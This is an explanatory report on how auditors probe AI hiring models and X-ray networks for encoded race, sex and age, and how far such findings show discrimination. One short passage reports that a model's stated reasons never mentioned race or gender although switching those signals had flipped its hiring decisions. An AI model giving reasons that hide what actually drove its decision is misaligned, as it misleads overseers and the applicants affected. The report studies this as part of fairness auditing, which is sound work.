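# Internal detection of race, sex and age in AI models as evidence of discrimination

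## What does it mean for a model to detect race, sex or age?

Employers, lenders and hospitals use AI models to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to and whose scan needs attention first. The law forbids them to base many such decisions on protected attributes, such as race, sex or age. A common precaution is to keep those attributes out of the data. Yet researchers can often recover a person's race or sex from the numbers a model computes while making a decision, even when nobody supplied it. Lawyers, auditors and regulators then have to decide how strongly that finding supports a claim of discrimination.

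People tend to report the discovery loosely, saying that the model "knows" the applicant is Black or "sees" that she is a woman. Such phrases conflate several facts, and the outcome of a case can depend on which of them has been established.

### One application, from text to score

Suppose someone applies for a job as a systems administrator. The employer does not ask about race, sex or age, and its software deletes names. But the résumé lists a degree from 1990 and membership of an alumni network of Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line like the Morehouse one to anonymised résumés to see how hiring models would respond.

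The employer screens applicants with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and instructs it to answer yes or no to whether an applicant should get an interview. The model first splits the text into words and parts of words and replaces each piece with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of arithmetic operations that combines each piece's numbers with those of other pieces and produces new lists. The numbers that the model computes internally while processing an input are called its activations, and programmers don't assign them meanings. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the activations into a probability for every possible next word, and the employer can treat the probability of "yes" as a score.

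Networks that read medical images are built in much the same way. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose layers reduce a chest X-ray to 1,024 numbers. A final "prediction layer" multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to estimate the chance of disease.

That last step shows how a model can represent an attribute without using it. Suppose the final activations were only two numbers, one that grows with relevant experience and one that is 1 for Black applicants and −1 for white applicants. The systems administrator has 3 and 1. If the weights are 2 and 0, he scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, and so does a white applicant with the same experience. The second number reveals his race but doesn't affect his score. If the second weight is −1 instead, he scores 5 and the white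 applicant scores 7.

In real networks, an attribute more often lies along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations, than in a single number. Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender at every layer of four open models, essentially by averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other. A zero weight on race at the end of a network doesn't rule out discrimination, because an earlier layer may already have lowered the experience number based on the race number.

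### Stated, guessable, encoded, used

Four things can be true of the administrator's race, and each needs its own evidence:

- *Stated*: the file gives the attribute outright, for instance in a ticked box.
- *Guessable*: a person or a program could infer it from the rest of the file, with better than chance success.
- *Encoded*: someone with access to the activations can recover it from them.
- *Used*: the encoded attribute changes the decision.

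The file does not state his race, but a reader could guess both his race and his sex from the college, and the date of his degree puts him in his late fifties. Nobody can tell from the file whether the model encodes any of this or whether it affects his score.

A text may state an attribute that can't be guessed once the statement is removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) came close to this case in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They had language models write German résumés from real job-matching profiles, each under a German or Turkish name, and then removed the names and neutralised gendered word forms. A classifier distinguished the Turkish-named résumés from the German-named ones with 50.0% accuracy on ChatGPT's output and 52.1% on Gemini's, which is about chance. For gender, the accuracies were 82.5% and 87.7%. Much of the difference came from one formally neutral word, *Fachkraft*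 (specialist), which the models used more often when writing for women.

A file can also contain evidence of an attribute that never reaches the model. For example, a program that reads only the list of certificates never receives the line about Morehouse. Sometimes only part of the evidence is lost. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained classifiers to predict gender from the résumés of applicants to American IT firms, after deleting names, gendered words and hobbies. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network that read the whole text scored 0.82. A simpler classifier that used word vectors, which are standard lists of numbers that represent words, scored 0.68. The simpler classifier may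 itself account for some of the gap, but the information available to a system also depends on how it represents the text.

Large language models do not encode everything about everyone either. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that predict an attribute from activations, on conversations between people and chatbots. On one dataset the probes mostly beat simple baselines in the later layers of Google's Gemma model, but their F1 scores in that study generally stayed below 0.3, where 1 is perfect. (F1 penalises both missed members of a group and false alarms, and the average used here gives small groups as much weight as large ones.)

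*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) notes that a model's internal state cannot hold more information about an attribute than its input does, so the model cannot encode an attribute that the file neither states nor gives away. If someone recovers the administrator's race from the activations, his file contained a clue, such as "Morehouse", and the model supplied the background knowledge that Morehouse is a historically Black college.

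In a dispute, the most important distinction is between encoding a person's sex, race or age and using it to make a decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen models approved male and female candidates, using résumés that signalled the candidate's sex. The gender gap was 0.03 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash and 0.11 for GPT-5.4-mini, neither distinguishable from zero. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92. A model that processes text well almost certainly encodes such a signal, so the two near-zero results suggest that those models encoded sex but made little use of it. The results do not prove this, because sex could have affected individual decisions in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average.

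The Morehouse line, by contrast, did affect decisions. When the instructions included a description of Meta's company culture, the models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants with ties to Morehouse or Howard, another historically Black institution, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory. In this test and a companion one with a highly selective employer, gaps in interview rates reached 7.6 percentage points. US employment law also prohibits discrimination against white applicants. The researchers concede that a college also signals prestige and region. Their best evidence that race affected the decisions is that the gap shrank when they neutralised the race direction, which they had computed from a separate set of invented cases.

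Ordinary speech blurs these distinctions, particularly with the word "proxy", which means a permitted piece of information that stands in for a protected attribute. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) contrasts "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" with "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes a correlation that would exist even if no lender had ever built a model, while the second describes what one model does.

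Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal whether race or gender affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks asked Claude 4 Sonnet for its reasons on 63 résumés where switching the demographic signal had flipped the decision. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Why models learn attributes that nobody gave them

Networks are trained to make predictions, and protected attributes help with many of them. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and a text about a Morehouse graduate is more likely to continue with "he" than with "she". In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for such learned associations in three open models. They found separate internal units tied to the names of racial groups, Chinese surnames, Caribbean countries and colonial history, rather than a single race unit that an engineer could switch off. The vocabulary associated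 with clinical notes also differed in part, with "African" for notes that named a patient's race and "Haiti" and "Caribbean" for notes that only implied it through a language or country of origin.

Medical images can contain signs of race that experts cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on data from outside the training set. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, so build does not explain the result, and one ninth of an image usually worked nearly as well as the whole. Because these networks were trained to predict race, the result is evidence that race can be predicted from a scan. Training could also lead a diagnostic network to detect race if race and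 disease are correlated in its training data.

A model can also learn to detect these traits because they help it predict past decisions. Amazon built a résumé screener on its hiring history, in which men had been more likely to get the job. The tool received no field for gender, but, as Parasurama and Sedoc recount, it learned to tell men's résumés from women's by words such as "executed" and "captured". This doesn't require malice. The Stanford AI Lab gives the extreme example of a bank that must predict customers' incomes from gender alone. Its most accurate method is to predict the average man's income for men and the average woman's for women.

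### Why deleting the field fails

Computer scientists call leaving out protected attributes "fairness through blindness" or "fairness through unawareness". *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) already described the standard way around it, "redundant encoding", in which other data duplicate the missing attribute. A familiar example is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. "Encoding" in this phrase refers to the data that go into a model, but elsewhere in this report it refers to activations.

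Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much an employer would have to delete from résumés to hide gender from a model. They matched men and women by experience, degree and skills, so that occupation would not reveal gender. A simple word-counting classifier then scored 0.85 on full résumés, 0.78 without names and other identifiers, and 0.75 without gendered words. Removing hobbies did not lower the score further. The stronger network, which scored 0.82, still scored 0.72 after they removed the 10,000 features that most strongly indicated gender, and it came close to guessing only after they removed 40,000. Once the score fell below about 0.7, the separate model that predicted which applicants would get a callback began to perform worse. Some of the same words indicate both gender and merit, so past some point an employer cannot remove information about gender without also removing information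 about merit.

The clues that remain can be ordinary. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from these details, but lost nearly all of that ability when the researchers removed the languages. It inferred gender from several weak hints combined. Across eighteen models, the variants that suggested Chinese men did best most often. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so ethnicity and gender will usually be harder to infer from real résumés.

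Deleting the attribute can even make a model less fair. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested deletion in four public-policy settings. It reduced disparities somewhat in two of them, changed nothing in a housing-safety model, and made a model for inmates' mental health slightly less fair. Deleting the proxies as well would require a list of them, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that neither courts nor programmers have an agreed test for what belongs on it.

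### What the law forbids

In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. For example, a garage owner might reject a woman for a mechanic's job and hire a man with the same certificates because he wants no women in the workshop. The claimant usually has to prove intent, though a court may infer it from the difference in treatment.

Disparate impact, also a US legal theory, covers a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification, even if there was no bad motive. An example is a rule that every mechanic must be six feet tall when the work does not require height.

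In British and EU law, direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. An owner who turns a woman away because of her sex has discriminated directly, even if the aim was to spare her the customers' jokes.

A claimant can prove disparate impact from outcomes, without examining the inside of the model. Disparate treatment and direct discrimination depend on the reason for a decision, so the inside of the model becomes relevant. *Private Again* (2026) points out that a disparate-treatment claimant has to show what the defendant could have known about her, and that it treated a comparable person outside her group better. An employer that deleted the race field will say that it didn't know her race. She could respond with a finding that its model had reconstructed race.

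### Who would rely on the finding, and for what

A rejected applicant such as Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday over more than a hundred failed applications, would like internal detection to show that the screening system had information about his protected attributes and used it. The defendant may try to show that the activations contain no trace of the attribute, or concede the trace and argue that the decision never depended on it. An auditor may be content with a warning about where to test next. A regulator needs a measure that gives comparable results across many firms and that a firm cannot satisfy by hiding the attribute from a particular test.

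Researchers disagree about how strongly a model's encoding of race, sex or age, by itself, suggests discrimination. Some see it as a serious warning. Gichoya and colleagues say that the ability to predict race is not the important issue, but that it creates an enormous risk for every use of such models in medical imaging. Others think encoding matters only if the model uses the information. Leininger and colleagues call recoverable information a prerequisite for bias but do not treat it as direct evidence of discriminatory hiring. Still others would judge a system by its outcomes rather than its internals.

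The value of internal detection as evidence of discrimination depends largely on how often harmless models also encode protected attributes. Glocker and colleagues compare one common internal test to a medical test that catches every true case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. If most models that ignore race still encode it, a positive result is weak evidence that any particular model uses race.

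## How do auditors look for protected attributes inside a model?

Auditors usually run a probing audit. They take files from people whose race, sex or age they already know, record the model's activations for each file, and check whether a probe can predict the attribute from the activations alone. This takes little computation. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested six language models using about ten minutes on a graphics card and several hours on ordinary processors. Interpreting the probe's score is harder, because a probe can do well or badly for reasons that have little to do with the model.

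### From files to a score

To find out whether a résumé screener encodes sex, an auditor might collect a few thousand résumés from people who have stated their sex. She deletes the names if the employer does, then runs each résumé through the screener with the employer's instructions and saves the activations at one layer.

A language model computes a separate list of numbers for every piece of the text, so an auditor also has to choose which lists to use. *It's How You Ask* (2026) averaged the lists over the whole text, which can dilute a clue in a single word. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) used the list from the point just before the model answered, which can miss information that the model computed earlier and did not carry forward. Accuracy also depends on the layer. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe for whether the name signed under a message was a man's or a woman's reached 72% accuracy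 at layer 5 and between 61% and 68% at most other layers. An auditor who tries thirty layers and reports the best one will overstate the result, unless she picks the layer using one set of files and tests the probe on another.

The probe itself is usually a logistic regression:

p(s = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, and s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the sigmoid function to convert the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the known answers as well as possible, but does not change the screener.

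The simplified applicant from the previous section had activations of 3 for experience and 1 for race. A race probe with weights 0 and 2 and a constant of 0 gives him a total of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of being Black. A white applicant whose second activation is −1 gets a total of −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability.

Auditors score a probe on held-out files, which were not used to train it. A layer can contain far more numbers than the auditor has files, and a probe with that many weights can fit its training files perfectly by chance. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) calculated that a linear probe for one layer of a common image network would need about 101 million weights, so the researchers first reduced the activations to fewer numbers. Auditors also have to keep all the files from one person together,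 in either the training set or the held-out set. Otherwise the probe can score well by identifying people from its training files.

### Why 85% accuracy can mean little

Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 résumés, 800 from men and 200 from women, and the probe classifies 850 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 85%, only slightly better than the 80% a program would get by labeling every résumé "man." The probe might have identified 780 of the men and only 70 of the women, missing almost two thirds of the women.

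Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates for the two groups. Here it is (97.5% + 35%) / 2, or about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random woman above a random man, is also unaffected by the sizes of the groups, and it doesn't depend on where the auditor sets the cut-off between "man" and "woman". If a probe gives every woman a 40% probability of being a woman and every man a 10% probability, a cut-off of 50% classifies everyone as a man, and the balanced accuracy is 50%. The AUROC is still 1, because the probe ranks every woman above every man.

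### What to compare the score with

Even a high AUROC needs a comparison, and the most informative one is often a similar classifier trained on the text of the files, without using the model. Garg made this comparison for probes from 2024 that predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier that used only counts of short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations was 92% to 98% accurate.

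Garg treats the text-only score as a floor and the best possible score as a ceiling, and asks how much of the gap between them the probe closes:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. That quarter could be noise, because the margin of error on the floor ran from 0.89 to 0.94. The probes did recover gender from the activations, but they offered no evidence that the model had worked out anything a word count would miss. The conversations came from chatbots that had been told to play users of a given age or gender and to let it show.

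Auditors can also compare the model with an untrained network that has the same structure but random weights. Such a network still preserves much of the information in its input, so a probe can often recover some of it. To account for this in their test of chest X-ray models, Glocker and colleagues probed a network with random weights and one trained on everyday photographs, alongside the disease detectors. They also probed detectors trained only on white patients or only on men. If a probe scores no better on the disease detector than on the random network, training on diagnoses did not create the encoding.

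Later measurements suggest that this control matters a lot for race. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, probed six image models on 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. The probes distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of at least 0.71 for every model, although four of the six had learned from ordinary images rather than medical ones. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, got a higher race score from a general-purpose image model (0.76) than from one trained on biomedical images and captions (0.68). A litigant who found an AUROC of 0.75 in a hospital's diagnostic model therefore could not conclude that the model had learned race from biased diagnoses, because a model that had never been trained on diagnoses might score as high.

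A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. In 2019 the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random. They worked with single words, but the idea carries over to résumés. The auditor gives every college in her sample a random label, A or B, and trains a second probe to predict the label from the activations. This probe can succeed on held-out résumés only by memorising which college got which letter. If it scores nearly as high as the probe for sex, the score for sex may also come from memorised colleges. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

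Auditors prefer linear probes to small neural networks partly because neural networks can memorise more. But a linear probe only finds information that lies along a direction. Askari and Golnari removed most of the information about patients' sex that linear probes could find in one X-ray model. Afterwards, a linear probe scored 0.68 and a neural-network probe scored 0.99. An auditor using only the linear probe would have badly underestimated how much information remained.

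### New names, new formats, new populations

A probe may learn a quirk of the sample instead of the attribute. Hu and colleagues trained probes on clinical notes that implied a patient's race through a language or country, then checked which words the model associated with each probe's direction. In all the models they tested, the words for the "White" probe related to Russia and Eastern Europe. Russian was the most common language recorded for white patients in that dataset. Such a probe could pass a held-out test on notes from the same hospital but fail on notes from a town with no Russian speakers.

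The remedy is to test on files that differ from the training files in some way that shouldn't matter. An auditor can train on one set of names and test on another, or train on résumés and test on cover letters. When Garg trained the word-counting program on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy for gender fell from 92% to 76%. The program had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a woman. *Readable, Faithful, Used* applied a stricter version of this test to a probe that predicted how demographic groups answer opinion questions. The researchers always scored the probe on a group absent from its training data and compared it with a baseline that predicted the average answer of the other groups.

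The share of files that contain any clue matters even more. Hai and Li probed their six models for gender, race, religion and age. The AUROC was 1.00 for every model and attribute when every text contained an explicit marker, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". It fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of texts contained one.

Most of the drop occurs because 70% of the texts in each group have no marker. If one text is drawn from each group, the chance that neither has a marker is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and then the probe can only guess. In the other 51% of cases, at least one text has a marker, and a perfect probe ranks the pair correctly. The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49 / 2, or about 0.755, however clearly the model encodes the markers that are present. A company that tests its screener on a realistic mix of files can therefore report a modest score even if the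 model encodes the group of nearly every applicant whose file has a marker.

A low score may also come from a small sample. With 50 men and 50 women in the test set, a probe that has learned nothing will score above 0.55 about one time in five. Hai and Li conclude that auditors whose sample is too small to detect the attribute should say so, and should not call the model unbiased. By their calculation, detecting clues that are half as common takes about four times as many files. Some analysts split one sample into training and test files five different ways and treat the five scores as independent evidence. Hai and Li found that, on pure noise, this practice produced false alarms in 22% to 37% of trials, where the intended rate was 5%.

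### When the race labels are guesses

All of this assumes the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Many employers and lenders don't record race, so an auditor may have to estimate it from names, sometimes combined with addresses, and train the probe to predict the estimate.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are Black and 800 are white. A program that guesses race from names labels 100 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones as Black. A probe that reproduces these labels exactly would score 100% against them, but it would identify only half of the Black applicants, and 40 of the 140 people it flags would be white. Measured against the applicants' actual race, its balanced accuracy would be (50% + 95%) / 2, or 72.5%.

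The errors are not random either. The program misses Black applicants whose names are common among white people. These applicants are the most interesting cases for studying hidden inference, because the model would have to detect their race from something other than the name. A model might encode their race accurately from colleges and neighbourhoods, but the audit would count each correct detection as a mistake. If the model does receive names, the probe may have found only the name that the label came from. Name-based labels are appropriate for the narrower question of whether the model distinguishes names that people associate with different races.

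Self-reported race avoids this circularity, and Gichoya and colleagues defend using it by arguing that discrimination follows social identity rather than genetic ancestry. However, they left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals had recorded ethnicity inconsistently. Askari and Golnari used labels that fold Hispanic patients into the racial groups, and they excluded anyone recorded as "Unknown" or "Other". A good score in either study doesn't show how well the models detect the people left out.

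### Looking without a probe

An auditor can compare group averages instead of training a probe. She computes a direction for sex, as Karvonen and Marks did for their hiring models, measures how far each held-out file lies along it, and calculates an AUROC from these distances.

The method has no weights to fit, so it has little room to memorise the sample. But the direction also includes every other difference between the groups. If most of the women in the sample are nurses and few of the men are, the direction partly represents nursing. The method also fails when two groups have the same average. If an activation is always 0 for men and either −2 or 2 for women, in equal numbers, both averages are 0 even though the activation reveals each person's sex.

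*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used a related approach on X-rays from 42,884 patients, plotting how each group was spread along the four directions in which the activations varied most. In a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, men and women differed clearly along all four. The plots showed no obvious separation in a model trained only on the CheXpert collection of X-rays. This is weak evidence that the second model doesn't encode sex, because the plots left out directions with less variation, and sex could lie along one of those.

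A sparse autoencoder requires no labelled files at all. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The d's make up the dictionary, which may have many thousands of entries. Training pushes nearly all of the a's to zero for any given text. Researchers then read the texts for which an entry is most active and name it, for example "women's colleges". This can reveal attributes that nobody thought to test for, whereas a probe detects only the attribute it was trained to detect.

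But the names are guesses. An entry that seems to stand for women may respond only to women's sport. An attribute may also be spread over many entries, as Hu and colleagues found race spread over separate neurons, so that a search for a single "race" entry finds nothing. And the sum only approximates the activations, so the attribute may be in the part that the autoencoder discards. Auditors therefore need to test a promising entry as they would a probe, on held-out data with known attributes. Hai and Li's warnings about sample size apply to this test too.

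### How networks came to recognise race in X-rays

Much of the present concern about hidden attributes goes back to a 2022 study by Gichoya and colleagues. They trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images, to predict whether a patient was Asian, Black or white. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and barely dropped on the other two collections. Networks trained on other kinds of image scored up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

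The researchers then looked for other explanations of the result. A model that received only age, sex, diagnoses and body build scored at most 0.65. The network still scored 0.94 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and 0.96 for Black patients when the brightest parts of the image, mainly bone, were hidden. It still worked after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that their own radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. A network trained on data with equal disease rates across the groups scored much lower, at 0.75, so patterns of illness may account for some of the performance.

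Glocker and colleagues point to a separate experiment in the study by Gichoya and colleagues that comes closer to an audit, because it started from a network trained to detect disease. Gichoya and colleagues froze that network, replaced its last layer with one that predicted race, and could predict race even where it was only weakly correlated with disease.

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, disputed how far such results generalise. They trained networks on hundreds of thousands of heart ultrasound videos from two Californian health systems. The networks predicted sex easily, but their AUROC for race at a second hospital was only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers then varied the make-up of the training data. When age and sex were evenly spread across the racial groups, the networks could hardly predict race. When nearly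 all the white patients were male and nearly all the others female, the AUROC for race approached 0.84, because a network could use sex to predict race. An imbalance in age had a similar effect, and across all the mixes the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, guarded against that shortcut by choosing 480 chest X-rays with equal numbers of each sex, age group and race. They used a logistic probe on CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and doctors' reports without demographic labels. The probe scored 0.78 for identifying Black patients. Three radiologists, each with over ten years of chest imaging experience, identified race from the same images only marginally better than chance. So balancing the sample lowers the probe's score for race but doesn't eliminate the signal,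 at least for chest X-rays.

### Recent measurements

The table gives AUROCs from probes on models that were not trained to predict the attribute. Ranges cover the models and datasets in each study.

| Source | Material | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hai and Li | Short texts, all with a marker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hai and Li | Short texts, 30% with a marker | 0.67–0.72 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.71–0.73 |
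| Yang and colleagues | Chest X-rays, balanced sample | 0.92 | 0.78 (Black patients) | 0.94 (ages 18–40) |
| Kim and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 0.94 (average) | 0.71–0.90 (Black or white) | different scale |
| Askari and Golnari | Chest X-rays | 0.89–1.00 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.72–0.90 |

In X-rays, sex is consistently easier to recover than race. In text, how well an attribute can be recovered depends mostly on the clues the text contains. Hai and Li tested six language models, five of them small ones from 2018 and 2019. The sixth, Qwen2.5-7B, is about sixty times larger than the smallest GPT-2, yet on the mixed texts those two models scored within 0.02 of each other for sex, race and age. The texts were short and built from templates, and an explicit "he" or "she" is a far stronger clue than most résumés contain once an employer has removed the names. An AUROC for a hiring model is therefore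 hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports what share of the applications revealed the attribute, and how.

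## Can a model encode a protected attribute without using it?

A model can easily encode a protected attribute without using it. A probe applies its own weights to the activations, and these differ from the weights in the model's next layer. If a probe recovers sex perfectly, the information is available at that layer, but the rest of the model may not use it. This is the main weakness of internal detection as evidence of discrimination.

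### Three small models

The simplified screener in the first section gave race a weight of 0. With sex in its place, where h1 is years of relevant experience and h2 is 1 for women and −1 for men, the formula is:

score = 2·h1 + 0·h2

A probe can read every applicant's sex from h2, yet changing h2 never changes a score.

In real models, the activations that encode sex are rarely so separate from those that determine the score. Suppose the screener has no h2, but the men who apply have four years of experience on average and the women two, perhaps because more of the women are recent graduates. If the standard deviation within each group is two years, a randomly chosen man has more experience than a randomly chosen woman about 76% of the time. A probe given only h1 therefore predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.76, and h1 now also determines the score. If the employer interviews everyone who scores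 above 6, about 69% of the men and 31% of the women get an interview.

This model scores applicants on experience, which an employer may lawfully consider if the job requires it, so a man and a woman with equal experience always get equal scores. An auditor could still truthfully report that the model encodes sex and that its decisions depend on the activation that encodes it. That result is poor evidence that the model treated anyone worse for being a woman. The gap in interview rates could support a claim of disparate impact, but the probe result does not strengthen that claim.

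A model can even use two activations that both differ by sex and still give men and women the same scores. Suppose the score is h1 + h2, and women typically have activations of 4 and 2, while men have 2 and 4. Subtracting h2 from h1 reveals an applicant's sex, but both groups score 6. Glocker and colleagues describe the same situation using coloured shapes, where combining the same two measurements in one way gives the colour and in another way gives the shape. They consider such a model potentially safe, unlike one in which the attribute and the outcome lie along the same direction and cannot be separated. They point out that a probe succeeds on both models and so cannot distinguish them.

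### Language models that encode more than they need

Researchers first demonstrated with grammar that a model can encode a property without using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.4% for a model trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses.

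Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors the researchers started with. When they started from random numbers instead, accuracy fell to about 61% for both models. Something similar probably happens when a company adapts a general language model to screen résumés. The general model already encodes sex, and the adapted one may keep that encoding whether or not it helps choose candidates.

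The researchers also built an artificial task in which a model had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The letter had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Larger models encoded more of this irrelevant information than smaller ones. All were tiny by current standards, so the effect may well be stronger in today's models.

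In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model needed the information it encoded. They trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT, an early language model, and removed the direction the probe relied on. They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. Because any damage to the activations might hurt predictions, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

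A probe on BERT could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Erasing that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe for broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, was 92% accurate, but erasing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions cut it only to 90%. So BERT's predictions depended on parts of speech but hardly at all on phrase beginnings, although probes could recover both. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property affected word prediction.

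The result for phrases comes from a test in which BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, erasing information about where phrases begin did lower accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. They also suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the information. The finding that the information is unused therefore applies only from this layer onwards, and only for this task.

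Based on such results, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several AI companies and universities, recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which other experiments then have to confirm.

### Can bias go while recognition stays?

If recognising a group and stereotyping it are separate processes, it should be possible to reduce one and keep the other. Shan and Mueller (*Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, 2025) tried this on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. They asked it to assign a gender or race to 400 names, which tests recognition, and to 41 occupations, which tests stereotyping. They measured bias by how far the model's answers for each occupation departed from an even split between groups. Then they used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that most influenced the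 model's answers about names, and switched those features off.

For gender, bias about occupations fell by 6.1% and accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. For race, bias fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. The model's bias is therefore at least partly separate from its ability to recognise names. A probe would probably have missed the drop in bias, since the model still recognised the names about as well as before.

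The experiment also shows why a feature that correlates with race may not be the one causing the bias. In the occupation task, switching off the features that correlated most closely with race lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% but barely reduced bias. This pattern did not hold for stereotypes about education, where switching off the most influential features increased bias by 75.5% and switching off the correlated ones reduced it by about 31%.

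Even the best gender intervention left most of the gender bias in place, so the experiment does not prove that bias and recognition can be fully separated. Labelling an occupation "male" is also very different from rejecting a woman who applies for it.

### What X-ray models encode and what they use

The closest evidence on protected attributes comes from medicine, because large public X-ray datasets include patients' race, sex, age and diagnoses.

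Glocker and colleagues tested how well a probe could identify Black patients from a disease detector and the control networks described earlier. The probe's AUROC was 0.78 for the detector, 0.79 for one trained only on white patients, 0.78 for the network trained on everyday photographs and 0.67 for the one with random weights.

Glocker and colleagues then trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's, but it detected disease no better than the ordinary detector. This could mean that race doesn't help with diagnosis, or that the ordinary detector was already using race. They favour the first explanation, because a detector that relied on race should have encoded it about as strongly as the network trained to predict it.

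However, their detectors worked better for some groups than for others. In one collection, after they balanced the test patients by race, age and disease rates, the detector found 78% of cases of fluid around the lungs in white patients and 72% in Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the model's encoding of race caused this difference, but could not rule out a weak effect.

Kim and colleagues measured encoding and use separately for 24 patient characteristics, across six image models and ten X-ray findings. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained the output layer on what remained and recorded how much its AUROC for the findings fell.

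| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average loss after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover but among the least useful. Heart failure was harder to recover, but removing it reduced performance the most. The size of the loss depended mainly on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding being predicted, which explained about half of the variation. How strongly the model encoded the characteristic explained less than one additional percentage point. Age was both well encoded and useful because an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs are more common in older people and visible on the image. Removing age caused a loss of 0.012.

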